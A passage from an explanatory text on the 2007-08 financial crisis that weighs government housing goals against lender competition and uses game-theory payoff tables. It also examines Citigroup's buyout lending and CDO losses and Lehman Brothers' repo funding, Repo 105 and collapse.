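Wallison and Pinto accept that buyers competed for bad loans but say the government started the competition. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to set affordable housing goals for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A minimum share of the homes they financed had to be for households earning no more than the median income of their area. The minimum began at 30%, which the companies met through their normal business. HUD raised it to 42% for 1997, 50% for 2001 and 56% by 2008, with tougher targets for poorer households.

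At 50%, the companies needed one qualifying loan for every loan that didn't qualify. Only about 30% of prime loans qualified, so the companies had to look for the rest among people with weaker credit or small down payments. Other buyers were under similar pressure. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government mortgage insurer, served the same households, and the Community Reinvestment Act required banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. Wallison argues that none of these buyers was seeking profit, so fear of losses did not stop them. Their money kept house prices rising for ten years, which hid the defaults that would normally have ended the boom much earlier. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also borrow so cheaply that they outbid private firms for the best of the risky loans and left those firms with the worst.

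There is good evidence that the housing goals influenced what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. In 2003 Freddie Mac paid Washington Mutual $100 million to swap about $6 billion of apartment-building loans for securities that Washington Mutual could turn back into loans after a year. Washington Mutual's annual report said that Freddie Mac did this to help meet its goals. Daniel Mudd, who ran Fannie Mae from 2005 to 2008, told the FCIC that the goals were very hard to meet.

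Wallison also argues that Wall Street followed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into risky loans, rather than the reverse. By his count, the two companies had bought at least $701 billion of subprime and other risky loans by 2001, when the private-label subprime market was still small. By mid-2008, he says, there were 27 million such loans, about half of all American mortgages, and government agencies or firms acting under government direction were responsible for 19.2 million of them.

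### What the two accounts dispute

Much of the disagreement is over which loans to count. The risky loans that Pinto attributes to Fannie Mae had a delinquency rate of 17.3%, and Freddie Mac's had 13.8%. Pinto was right to separate these from the companies' prime loans, which had rates of 2 to 3%, but their rates were also far below the 45% on loans that lenders themselves sold as subprime. Multiplying his loan counts by his delinquency rates gives an estimate of each group's share of the delinquent loans. The companies' own risky loans were about 42% of the 27 million loans he counts but only 27% of the delinquent ones. High-rate subprime loans, option ARMs and Alt-A loans from outside the two companies were 40% of the total and 62% of the delinquent ones, although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought some of the securities built from them.

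The accounts also differ on why the companies bought what they did. Wallison argues that the goals drove the purchases, and cites figures Fannie Mae gave the FCIC on how many of its risky loans counted towards them. The figures support him less than he suggests. In 2006, when the main goal was 53%, only 40% of Fannie Mae's Alt-A loans counted towards it, so buying one could help only if it replaced a prime loan that was even less likely to qualify. Alt-A loans counted well towards a separate goal for underserved areas, but that seems a weak reason for the two companies to double their purchases in a year. According to the same figures, Fannie Mae's private-label subprime securities were left out of the scoring in 2004, the year in which the two companies bought the most. Yet a Fannie Mae memo from March 2005 described the 2004 purchases as necessary for the goals, which is hard to reconcile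 with that exclusion.

The timing also only partly supports Wallison's account. The main goal rose from 42 to 50% in 2001, a level that he calls a turning point. The companies' purchases of subprime loans jumped from $65 billion in 2000 to $159 billion in 2001 and kept rising until 2003. That fits his account, although low interest rates were increasing mortgage lending of every kind. But bank examiners saw lending standards tighten in those years. Standards across the market fell from 2004, before the next increase in the goal, which was only two percentage points.

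Hennessey and colleagues, the three other Republicans on the commission, also disagreed with Wallison that housing policy alone could explain the crisis, though they agreed that it had contributed to bad mortgages. Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia had housing bubbles without American housing policy, and investors in the United States and Europe were underpricing risk in other markets, such as commercial property. The three also rejected the Community Reinvestment Act as a significant cause. They did not say which kind of securitizer led the fall in standards, only that both were partly responsible.

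Wallison answers that foreign bubbles burst with far fewer defaults. In 2009, 3.3% of Irish mortgages and 3.0% of Spanish ones were at least three months behind, compared with 9.5% in the United States. He attributes the gap to the poor quality of American loans. That probably explains much of it, but he also quotes testimony offering another explanation, that lenders in other developed countries routinely pursue borrowers for whatever they still owe after a foreclosure, which makes walking away from a mortgage more costly.

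The goals probably explain much of what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought through 2003. Competition better explains why standards fell across the market from 2004 and why the two companies then bought so many Alt-A loans.

If Wallison is right about the whole period, the word "race" is misleading. Private lenders were responding to a demand that the government had created, and if they had agreed to keep their standards, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have missed their legal targets, a problem only Congress or HUD could have fixed. If Simkovic is right, it was a race, and either a dominant buyer or a rule binding every securitizer could have slowed it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then be late and rather unsuccessful defectors. They lost business while they were stricter than their rivals, loosened their standards without winning it back, and regained it only when the rivals collapsed.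 By September 2008 the government was running both companies.

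## Citigroup: why one bank said it could not stop alone

A rule binding every firm might have slowed the race in mortgages. In the summer of 2007 Charles Prince, who had run Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, since October 2003, asked for such a rule in a neighbouring market. People remember him mainly for a remark to the Financial Times, but they usually leave out its beginning, "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated." He meant that there would be trouble once money was no longer easy to borrow. He went on to say that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing.

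Prince was talking about loans for private-equity buyouts, not mortgages. A private-equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Banks arranged these "leveraged loans" and tried to sell most of them on to investors. Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* reproduces the newspaper's headline of 9 July 2007, which described Prince as bullish on buy-outs. According to Time, he also denied that Citigroup, one of the biggest lenders to private equity, was pulling back. He expected the lending boom to end at some point, but he thought there was too much money available for the turmoil in subprime mortgages to end it. The funding crisis began about a month later, in August 2007.

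### The request for an order

In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said private-equity firms had pushed the banks into loan terms that were good for the borrowers and bad for the lenders. He said the loans were legal, and the question was whether they were smart. He believed in 2007, and still believed in 2010, that no major bank could stop making them on its own.

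The banks could not stop together either. He said that if he had called his counterparts and proposed that they all refuse, smart lawyers would have told him he was going to jail. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on the terms they will offer, even if the agreement would make them safer.

On 26 June 2007, about two weeks before the newspaper interview appeared, Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, held a dinner for the heads of the big banks and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. Paulson later wrote in his memoir that Prince had asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks. Prince confirmed this, though he was unsure of the exact date. He had told the others at the dinner that the banks could not tighten their terms individually and were not allowed to do so as a group, so the authorities should consider ordering them all to.

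By 2010 Prince had an obvious reason to say he had asked for help, so it matters that Paulson also remembered the question.

At the commission's public hearing in April 2010, Prince added that if a bank told its bankers to sit out the market until terms became more sensible, they would leave, and the bank would have nobody to do the business when it wanted to return.

### What an order would change

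Suppose two banks compete for buyout loans. The figures below are invented profits for each bank, after any losses on the loans.

| | Bank B holds back | Bank B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| Bank A loosens | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

This is the earlier two-lender game, with amounts instead of ranks. Each bank gets 4 more by loosening, whatever the other does, so both loosen and together get 16 instead of 20.

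Promises to hold back would not help much, even if antitrust law allowed them, because a bank that trusted its rival's promise would still gain 4 by breaking its own. But if a regulator orders both banks to hold back and sets a fine of more than 4 for loosening, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Each bank then gets 10, which is 2 more than it had without the order. A bank can therefore sincerely ask a regulator to forbid something it is still doing. The order has to cover both banks, because an order to A alone would cut A's profit from 8 to 4.

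Could the banks have managed without an order, given that they met in the same market year after year? Suppose each holds back until the other loosens, and then loosens for good. A bank that breaks ranks gains 4 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, those later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, and restraint pays when

2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4, or *d* ≥ 2/3.

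Two patient banks could hold back this way without discussing it. A dozen lenders would find it much harder, because they may not be able to tell which of them loosened its standards first. It is harder still if the people in charge don't expect to be there in a few years.

The table leaves out the borrowers. If banks had tightened their terms, private-equity firms would have paid more for loans or got fewer, and some of the extra profit of 2 per bank would have come at their expense. Antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of gain. A regulator considering Prince's request would have had to ask how much of it was about safety and how much about profit margins.

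A regulator's order also applies only to the lenders it supervises. The OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC (2013) issued joint guidance on leveraged lending to all the institutions they supervised, covering underwriting standards, stress tests and loans awaiting sale. This was close to what Prince had wanted nearly six years earlier. But guidance is weaker than an order, and a lender that none of the three agencies supervised could still take the 14.

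An order limiting new lending would have come late even in June 2007. Banks had already committed to loans for deals that had not closed, and the order would not have released them from those commitments.

### Managers who follow each other

Prince argued that a bank could not bear the consequences of holding back alone. *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (Rajan, 1994) offers a different explanation, in which the bank may well be able to bear them but its manager cannot.

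Outsiders judge a bank by its earnings because they cannot see the quality of its loans. A manager who cares about his reputation over the next year or two can keep earnings up by lending freely, for instance by giving a struggling borrower a new loan to pay the old one. If he stops, his results get worse, and how much that hurts him depends on the other banks. If he reports a return of 8% while his peers report 15%, observers conclude that he is bad at his job, but if everyone reports 8%, they blame the economy. Each manager therefore goes on lending while the others do and admits his losses when they admit theirs, so lending standards across the industry can loosen and tighten more than changes in the borrowers would justify. Rajan found support for the theory in the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

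Prince's description of his job fits this fairly well. Analysts published estimates of Citigroup's earnings, and investors held the bank to them. Every day he received a report comparing the investment bank's revenue with its forecast. The report for 2 August 2007 recorded a loss of $49 million, $162 million worse than planned. It must be hard to run a business that way and explain every quarter why you have chosen to shrink it. This doesn't prove that short horizons drove Citigroup's lending, though. *Bank Credit Cycles* (Gorton and He, 2005) found that the relative performance of rival banks helped predict later lending in the credit card market, which suggests that banks react to each other's results. But its theory is about how carefully banks check borrowers, not about managers' reputations.

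Prince's and Rajan's explanations imply different remedies. If a bank cannot stop alone, only a rule for every bank will help. If the problem is that shareholders judge managers over too short a period, one bank's board could help by judging its managers over a longer one, without asking a regulator. The point about staff falls between the two. Bankers leave a cautious bank because a less cautious one will hire them, and an order binding every bank would remove much of the temptation to leave.

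Kay (2008), in *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, was sceptical of economic explanations of this kind. He accepted that they were partly right, but pointed out that financial panics are older than Wall Street bonuses and limited liability. He took Prince's remark about dancing as a description of how people behave in groups rather than of a calculation. That is plausible for many bankers in 2007, but it fits Prince less well, at least on buyout loans, because by asking the authorities to stop him he showed that he had noticed what the group was doing and wanted it to end.

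### Failing together

A bank might also not want to be cautious alone because it expects a rescue only if many other banks are in trouble at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models this incentive and cites Prince's remark.

In their model, banks choose how much short-term debt to use. More short-term debt lets a bank grow larger on the same capital, but the bank must find new money quickly if a shock comes. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but it cannot limit the cut to banks in trouble. Cheap money therefore also goes to bad projects elsewhere, and the cut encourages the next round of risk-taking and damages the central bank's credibility. This harm is about the same whether the cut saves one bank or twenty, so the central bank will let a few banks fail but will step in if enough are in danger.

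To see how this affects a single bank, suppose there are ten. A rescue costs the authorities 35 no matter how many banks need it, and each failure would cause 10 in damage, so they step in only when at least four banks would otherwise fail. A safe bank earns 5 every year. A risky bank earns 9 in a normal year. In a crash, which comes one year in five, it loses 20 without a rescue and breaks even with one.

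| How many of the other nine banks are risky | Average yearly profit if this bank is safe | Average yearly profit if this bank is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 5 | 3.2 |
| Three or more | 5 | 7.2 |

A bank's best choice is to play safe if most of the others do, and to gamble if enough of them gamble. In the payoff table for buyout loans, by contrast, loosening is the better choice whatever the rival does. Here a bank would willingly play safe if it were confident that the rest would too.

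Farhi and Tirole also let the banks choose what kind of risk to take, and found that they choose risks that go wrong at the same time as other banks' risks. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, since a firm usually does best by having money when others are short of it. Farhi and Tirole propose limiting short-term debt, mainly at the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to save. Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in the model, because many small banks that take the same risks would force a rescue just as a few large ones would.

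The model explains Prince's request less convincingly. In the example, the banks earn 7.2 each when they all gamble and 5 when they all play safe, with the public paying the difference, so they would have good reason to oppose a rule. But Prince wanted a rule, and he thought the banks were losing out to private-equity firms, which is the situation in the payoff table.

It may be a better description of how Citigroup funded itself. Banks held mortgage securities and other assets in separate funds that sold commercial paper, short-term debt that borrowers usually have to replace within weeks. The banks had promised to support these funds if they could no longer sell the paper. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 such paper connected with Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, equaled 77.4% of its equity. In a crisis, Citigroup's funds and those of other banks would all need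 money at once. But heavy use of short-term funding does not show that anyone at Citigroup was counting on a rescue, and Prince attributed the pressure to competition.

### Shrinking without leaving

Prince described a choice between making the loans and refusing them, but a bank also has options in between. It can take a smaller part of each loan, turn down the worst deals, sell its share sooner or limit how much it holds. In the payoff table, a bank facing a loose rival earns 8 if it loosens fully and 4 if it doesn't loosen at all. If profit changes in proportion, loosening by a quarter less lowers its profit from 8 to 7, a drop a bank could bear.

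A bank can also match its rivals' terms and hold more capital against the loans, which would not drive borrowers away. Shareholders might complain about the lower return on equity. That is the pressure on managers that Rajan described, but it does not threaten the bank's existence.

Prince could reply that the costs would not be proportional. A private-equity firm wants a bank that can commit to a large loan quickly, and it may stop calling one that often says no. The bank could then lose advisory work too, since Prince said the buyout loans involved Citigroup's advisory business as well as its lending. And if the best bankers leave during the first year of restraint, the bank may never regain its position. These are reasonable points, and shrinking would probably cost more than the simple sum implies.

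The best evidence that one bank could hold back alone comes from Citigroup's own mortgage business. In April 2007 Prince told a conference in Los Angeles that the bank had not made option ARMs or other loans on which a subprime borrower's debt could grow. Divisions of Citigroup were still among the biggest subprime lenders by 2007, but the bank gave up loans that its chief executive thought were wrong for customers while rivals such as Countrywide kept making them. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the consumer business had put up with the lost revenue for several years, and Citigroup survived the decision without difficulty.

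The restraint did not extend to the whole company. Prince agreed that Citigroup's securitization business bought types of mortgage that its own mortgage business would not make. An investigator also showed him a list of credit lines to mortgage lenders totalling more than $11 billion. The list included a line to New Century that opened in August 2006 and closed in March 2007, shortly before the company went bankrupt. Prince said he had learned of such lines only at the end of his time at the bank, and that financing lenders so directly was inconsistent with his instructions. One of his lawyers pointed out that each line had written rules on which loans it could finance, and Prince did not know whether any of the money had gone into the loans he objected to. But a bank that refuses to make a type of loan and then buys it from other lenders loses some revenue while still taking on much of the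 risk.

### The losses nobody asked to be saved from

Citigroup's largest losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and had little to do with buyout loans. CDOs were securities that banks built from other debts and cut into layers, as they did with mortgage pools. The CDOs behind these losses contained mainly the lower layers of subprime mortgage securities. Citigroup had kept the top layer of the CDOs, called "super-senior", which takes losses last.

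The super-senior layer looked safe because good loans in one part of the country were supposed to offset bad ones elsewhere. Suppose a CDO contains one lower layer from each of 100 equal-sized mortgage pools, and each layer absorbs the losses between 5% and 10% of its pool. The super-senior layer is the top 60% of the CDO, so its holders lose nothing until 40 of the 100 layers are worthless.

- If 20 pools in one region lose 10% and the rest do well, 20 of the layers are worthless and the super-senior holders are untouched.
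- If every pool in the country loses 10%, all 100 layers are worthless, and so is the super-senior one.

The mortgages in the second case are still worth 90% of what lenders advanced, but an investment that seemed almost free of risk is now worth nothing. The calculation depends on the pools not going bad at the same time.

Banks had once passed much of this risk to the insurer AIG. When AIG began to cut back in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, securities firms kept more of the risk from their own deals, which let them go on producing CDOs. Competition may have played a part. But while private-equity firms were demanding easier loans, no customer was demanding that Citigroup keep the top layers of CDOs, and Prince never said the bank was forced to.

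Prince said he had not known about them. In June 2007, the month of the dinner in New York, he was asking regulators to restrain one business. That same month, his staff gave another regulator, the SEC, a presentation on Citigroup's subprime exposure. It reported an open super-senior position of $14.6 billion but left this out of the subprime totals, because the rating agencies put the chance of default below 0.01%. At that rate, the expected loss would be less than $1.5 million, even if a default destroyed the whole position. Prince did not recall having this information at the time.

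Prince first heard that the positions were a concern in mid-September, when Thomas Maheras, co-head of the investment bank, mentioned them at a regular management meeting. About a week later he learned that Citigroup had also given "liquidity puts", promises to provide funding if no one would buy commercial paper connected with the super-senior layers. Prince said that in almost daily calls over the following weeks, Maheras insisted the bank was "never going to lose a penny" on these layers. David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, was less sure. In October the rating agencies downgraded large numbers of mortgage-related securities, some from the top grade to junk within days.

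Citigroup's way of valuing the layers had made it harder to notice the problem. Barnes (2010), a former risk officer at the bank, testified that until late 2007 the bank valued its layers by comparing them with similar AAA-rated layers that had recently sold. This works only if the other buyers know what they are doing. While investors trusted the ratings, prices stayed up, and Citigroup took reassurance from them.

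One hint came on 30 July, when a member of Prince's public relations staff sent him a presentation that estimated the industry's total losses from falling CDO values at $50 billion to $100 billion. He did not remember reading it. When the investigator asked whether he had inquired that summer which layers Citigroup held, Prince called this an excellent question in hindsight, but said it would not have occurred to anyone, because everyone thought losses could reach only the lower layers. According to minutes that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) published, bank supervisors found in 2007 that senior management, the business and its risk managers had not fully appreciated the market risk of the super-senior layers. The supervisors said the same of the buyout loans waiting for sale, so even with those loans, Prince may have understood that the terms were poor without grasping how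 much the bank could lose.

The buyout loans look like defection by the test of awareness, because Prince knew the terms were bad, told the authorities so and kept lending. The CDOs look more like a serious mistake, at least at the top of the bank, unless somebody there had grounds for doubt and preferred not to ask. They also show a limit of the remedy Prince proposed. Regulators can order banks to hold back from a risk only if somebody has identified it, and an order on buyout lending would not have affected the super-senior layers of the CDOs.

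A 2007 risk review quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the subprime exposure of Citigroup's investment bank at $13 billion, not counting $16 billion of super-senior layers that it held directly and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar promises. Together these came to $56 billion. In November 2007 Citigroup announced writedowns of up to $11 billion (Attwood, 2007, *The music stopped for Prince, Jimmy went missing*), and Prince lost his job. The losses on CDOs eventually came to nearly $30 billion. If all of those losses fell on the $43 billion left out of the subprime figure, about two-thirds of it was gone.

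Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who was then a senior adviser and board member at Citigroup, testified that these losses were a substantial cause of the bank's troubles and led to the government's assistance. According to *Citi claims ignorance on risky investing* (Hobson, 2010), taxpayers gave the bank a $45 billion bailout. The government also agreed to bear most of any further losses on roughly $300 billion of the bank's assets, after Citigroup absorbed a first portion.

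## Lehman Brothers and the borrowing of the investment banks

Citigroup could fund itself partly with insured deposits and borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. The five big investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) relied on the credit markets instead. Between March and September 2008 Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell themselves, Lehman went bankrupt, and the other two came under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

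The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated the leverage of four of the firms from their annual reports. It did not include Bear Stearns.

| Assets divided by equity | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 18.7 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 24.2 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 23.7 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
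| Merrill Lynch | 17.2 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

All four had higher leverage in 2007 than in 2003. None reached the 40 to 1 that the FDIC gives for the group, perhaps because these are year-end figures and a firm can shrink its balance sheet for the reporting date. Leverage can also rise without new borrowing, because losses reduce equity. That probably explains part of Merrill Lynch's jump in 2007.

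Lehman's results show why high leverage was attractive. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the product of a court-ordered investigation into the bankruptcy, states that Lehman reported record revenue of nearly $60 billion and record earnings of more than $4 billion for fiscal 2007. Those earnings were only about 0.6% of Lehman's $700 billion of assets, but at least 16% of its $25 billion of capital. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, testified that the bank had four record years in a row from 2004 to 2007 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2009).

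### Borrowing overnight

Lehman borrowed much of its money through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a short-term loan with the securities as collateral, and the difference in price is the interest. The lender advances a little less than the securities are worth, and this gap, called a haircut, protects the lender if their price falls.

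Lehman borrowed more than $200 billion a day this way in 2008, mostly to finance assets that would take far longer to pay off. Suppose a bank borrows $200 billion against securities worth $204 billion, a haircut of about 2%. If lenders raise the haircut to 7%, they will lend only about $190 billion, and the bank has to find about $10 billion by the next morning. If the haircut stays the same but lenders who supplied a tenth of the money refuse to renew, the bank has to find $20 billion.

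The bank gets its securities back from the lenders who leave, so it is no poorer at first, but it needs cash to repay those lenders. If nobody else will lend against the securities, the bank has to sell them quickly. If they sell for 5% less than expected, it loses $1 billion on that day's sales. News of the loss then gives the remaining lenders a reason to leave.

Even a lender holding good collateral can have reason to stop lending to a shaky bank. Suppose a repo with that bank pays a tenth of a percentage point a year more than a loan to a safe one. Renewing a $1 billion repo for one night then earns the lender about $2,800 extra. If the bank fails overnight and the lender loses 1% when it sells the collateral, it loses $10 million. Renewing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure that night is below about 1 in 3,600. A lender that thinks the bank is sound may also leave because it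 expects other lenders to leave.

The SEC, which supervised the five investment banks, required each of them to keep enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. It assumed that somebody would always lend against good collateral, and the run on Bear Stearns in March 2008 proved this wrong. In a letter that the GAO published in 2009, SEC official Michael Macchiaroli wrote that no parent company's pool of liquid assets can withstand a run.

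### Growing while others retreated

In 2006 Lehman decided to grow aggressively, take much more risk and increase its leverage. Valukas describes this as a change "from moving to storage". Lehman would keep more of the loans and property investments it acquired, putting its own capital at risk, rather than sell most of them on.

Subprime lenders began to fail soon afterwards. On 20 March 2007 Lehman's managers told the board that virtually all these lenders had cut back or gone out of business, but that the distress offered substantial opportunities, as it had in the late 1990s. Lehman reduced its subprime lending, continued making Alt-A loans, and expanded rapidly in commercial property and in buyout loans, which Prince wanted regulators to restrain.

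Lehman bought assets while its rivals were retreating. This strategy can work, but the buyer needs funding that lenders can't suddenly withdraw, and it helps if prices have nearly finished falling. Lehman bought near the start of the fall, with money it had to borrow again every day. Its less liquid assets grew from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008, according to Financial Training Partners, a training firm. By then they were about seven times Lehman's capital, so a fall of about 14% in their value would have wiped it out.

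Lehman's own risk controls gave plenty of warning. The firm set limits on its "risk appetite", the amount it could expect to lose and still make a minimal profit, and compared its positions with them every day. It assured the SEC that the firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". But Valukas (2010) told Congress, in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, that when a deal would break the limit, management usually raised it.

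The largest example was Archstone, an apartment company. Lehman committed to the investment, its biggest ever, in May 2007, although it was already clear that the deal would put the firm over its limit. Lehman later wrote down its stake by hundreds of millions of dollars, and Valukas thought the writedowns should have been significantly larger.

The excess over the limit grew from a monthly average of $41 million in July 2007 to $670 million in October. By then Lehman was more than 20% over a limit it had recently raised. It ended the breach late in the year by raising the limit again.

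Lehman also had a limit on the size of a single deal. Management stopped enforcing it in late 2006 because the limit had lost the firm profitable business, and by July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded it. That summer some executives began to doubt that the firm could fund all its commitments. Ian Lowitt, later chief financial officer, remarked that firms have such limits because "markets do seize up".

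Lehman's stress tests, which estimated its losses in hypothetical crises, left out some of its riskiest assets, including commercial property. The tests it showed to the SEC produced losses of less than $4 billion. When staff added the missing assets as an experiment in 2008, one test produced a loss of $9.4 billion and another a loss of $13.4 billion, more than half of Lehman's capital.

Lehman's risk managers had little power to limit the risks they measured. SEC rules called for a risk department independent of the businesses it monitored, but in 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk department reported to the head of a business line instead of directly to senior management. A chief risk officer in that position has to raise objections with someone whose results may depend on ignoring them. Management overruled or disregarded the risk managers on Archstone and other deals. Valukas also found internal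 opposition to the growth in buyout loans and commercial property.

He nevertheless concluded that the investment decisions gave no grounds for suing the managers, because they had expected the deals to be profitable and the law leaves such judgments to them. The managers still meet the awareness test for defection, because they had daily figures showing that they were over their own limits. It is less clear that competition forced them to defect. They dropped the single-deal limit after losing business, which suggests that competition played a part, but in 2007 they were expanding while many rivals were cutting back.

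### Hiding leverage at the end of the quarter

By 2008 rating agencies and lenders were closely watching Lehman's "net leverage", a leverage ratio that leaves out some assets considered low-risk. Lehman made this ratio look lower with a type of repo that staff called Repo 105.

In an ordinary repo the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet, because the bank has to buy them back. But accounting rules let Lehman treat a repo as a sale if the securities were worth at least 105% of the cash it received. The trick worked as follows:

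1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman exchanged securities for cash and recorded a sale, which took the securities off its balance sheet.
2. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts both fell.
3. It calculated the quarter's leverage from the smaller balance sheet.
4. Seven to ten days into the new quarter, it paid back the cash and took the securities back.

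Repo 105 deals removed about $50 billion of assets from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net leverage of 12.1, but would have reported 13.9 if it had used ordinary repos. The difference of 1.8 implies that the capital in the calculation was about $28 billion (50 ÷ 1.8). To reach 12.1 without Repo 105, Lehman would have had to sell $50 billion of assets, probably at a loss, or raise about $4 billion of new capital.

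Lehman's global financial controller told Valukas that the Repo 105 transactions had "no substance" and that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet. One executive called them a "drug we r on" in an email. Lehman was using them regularly before its crisis, since an internal paper from February 2007 proposed raising that year's target for Repo 105.

Lehman did not disclose the practice to investors, rating agencies, regulators or its own board. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about it and did not question it. Valukas took no position on whether the accounting rules allowed Lehman to record the deals as sales, but he thought it plainly wrong to do so secretly on this scale. Lehman considered a change of 0.1 in net leverage material.

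This matters economically as well as legally, because lenders can't charge a bank more for leverage they don't know about. On 9 June 2008 Lehman announced its first quarterly loss since going public in 1994, and softened the news by saying it had cut its net leverage to below 12.5. Three days later it raised $6 billion from investors. The day after that, Donald Kohn, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote to its chairman, Ben Bernanke, that the only question was when and how Lehman would go out of business.

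Repo 105 probably gave Lehman some time, but it doesn't explain the collapse. The lenders who withdrew their funding in September did not know about it, and they had better-known reasons to worry.

### The last week

On 10 September 2008 Lehman forecast a quarterly loss of $3.9 billion, after losing $2.8 billion the previous quarter. It also told investors it had more than $40 billion of liquid assets. An internal document listed the amounts Lehman could readily turn into cash.

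| September 2008 | Readily available, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 9th | 24.7 |
| 10th | 9.4 |
| 11th | 7.0 |
| 12th | 1.4 |

Repo borrowing was more than $200 billion a day, so the lenders of about an eighth of it could have used up the whole $24.7 billion by refusing to renew.

Most of the difference between the announced figure and the real one on 9 September was collateral that Lehman had already given to its clearing banks, which settle a firm's trades and lend it money during the day. In June Citibank had asked for a $2 billion deposit as a condition of continuing to clear Lehman's trades. JPMorgan Chase had received $5 billion that month, and it took more than $9 billion after 8 September. Lehman could technically withdraw the Citibank deposit, but doing so would have disrupted or shut down the business that depended on it.

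In protecting themselves, the clearing banks used up the cash Lehman needed to pay everyone else. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, said in March 2009 that a firm's shortage of cash gets worse when clearing agencies seize collateral to cover their exposure to the firm (ThinkAdvisor, 2009).

The SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York each had part of this information months earlier, but neither told the other. The SEC learned of the Citibank deposit in June and thought Lehman should not count it as liquid, but did not make Lehman stop. The New York Fed knew by July about the $5 billion at JPMorgan Chase.

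Lehman's shares fell from $62.19 at the start of the year to $3.65 at the close on Friday 12 September. A sale to the British bank Barclays fell through that Sunday because Britain's regulator would not waive the required vote by Barclays' shareholders. American officials said they had no legal power to put capital into Lehman, and that its assets were too weak to serve as collateral for a large enough loan. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

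Lehman was not obviously healthy before the run, though a run can destroy even a healthy bank. Valukas attributes the loss of confidence to Lehman's heavy holdings of property and other assets that were losing value and hard to sell, followed by two huge quarterly losses. Lehman collapsed within days because it relied on overnight funding, but its lenders were afraid because of the decisions it had made in 2006 and 2007.

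### Goldman Sachs: fewer mortgages, similar funding

Goldman Sachs began to cut its mortgage exposure in December 2006, about three months before Lehman's managers told their board that the distress in the mortgage market was an opportunity. No regulator ordered Goldman to do this, which is evidence that a bank could pull back alone, at least from risks it held on its own books.

But Goldman's retreat protected Goldman more than it protected the financial system, because a firm that sells or hedges a mortgage security passes the risk to somebody else. Goldman's overall leverage rose in 2007 and ended the year not far below Lehman's, so the two firms differed mainly in what they owned.

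Goldman still depended on nervous lenders despite its better assets. On 21 September 2008, six days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve approved applications by Goldman and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. That put them under the Fed's supervision and gave lenders more reason to believe the Fed would support them. Goldman also took government capital that autumn, as other large banks did. Valukas thinks the remaining investment banks would have faced the same danger as Lehman if they had continued as before. Goldman's caution may well have kept its losses manageable, but nobody can know whether it would have survived the panic without public support.

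### Did a 2004 rule let leverage soar?

Many people blame the investment banks' leverage on a change the SEC made in 2004. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, said in October 2008 that the SEC had relaxed a limit on leverage and that Lehman could not resist the temptation. In a common version of this account, the SEC abolished a rule that had limited a firm's debt to 12 times its capital. Leverage rose from 2004 to 2007 at all four firms the GAO examined, which seems to fit the account.

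The SEC's reply depends on how the rule worked. The rule applied to broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities and hold customers' accounts, and not to their parent companies. Each broker-dealer had to calculate how much capital it needed and how much it had. To calculate how much it had, it started with its equity, added certain loans that ranked behind its other debts, and subtracted assets it could not sell quickly. It then subtracted a haircut from the value of each securities position to allow for possible losses.

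According to Macchiaroli's letter, the 12-to-1 limit was part of the calculation of required capital, which the SEC did not change. The 2004 change let some large broker-dealers set their haircuts with their own risk models instead of the percentages in the rule. The scheme was voluntary, and a firm that joined had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group (GAO 2004). The SEC said the purpose of the change was better oversight (SEC 2004).

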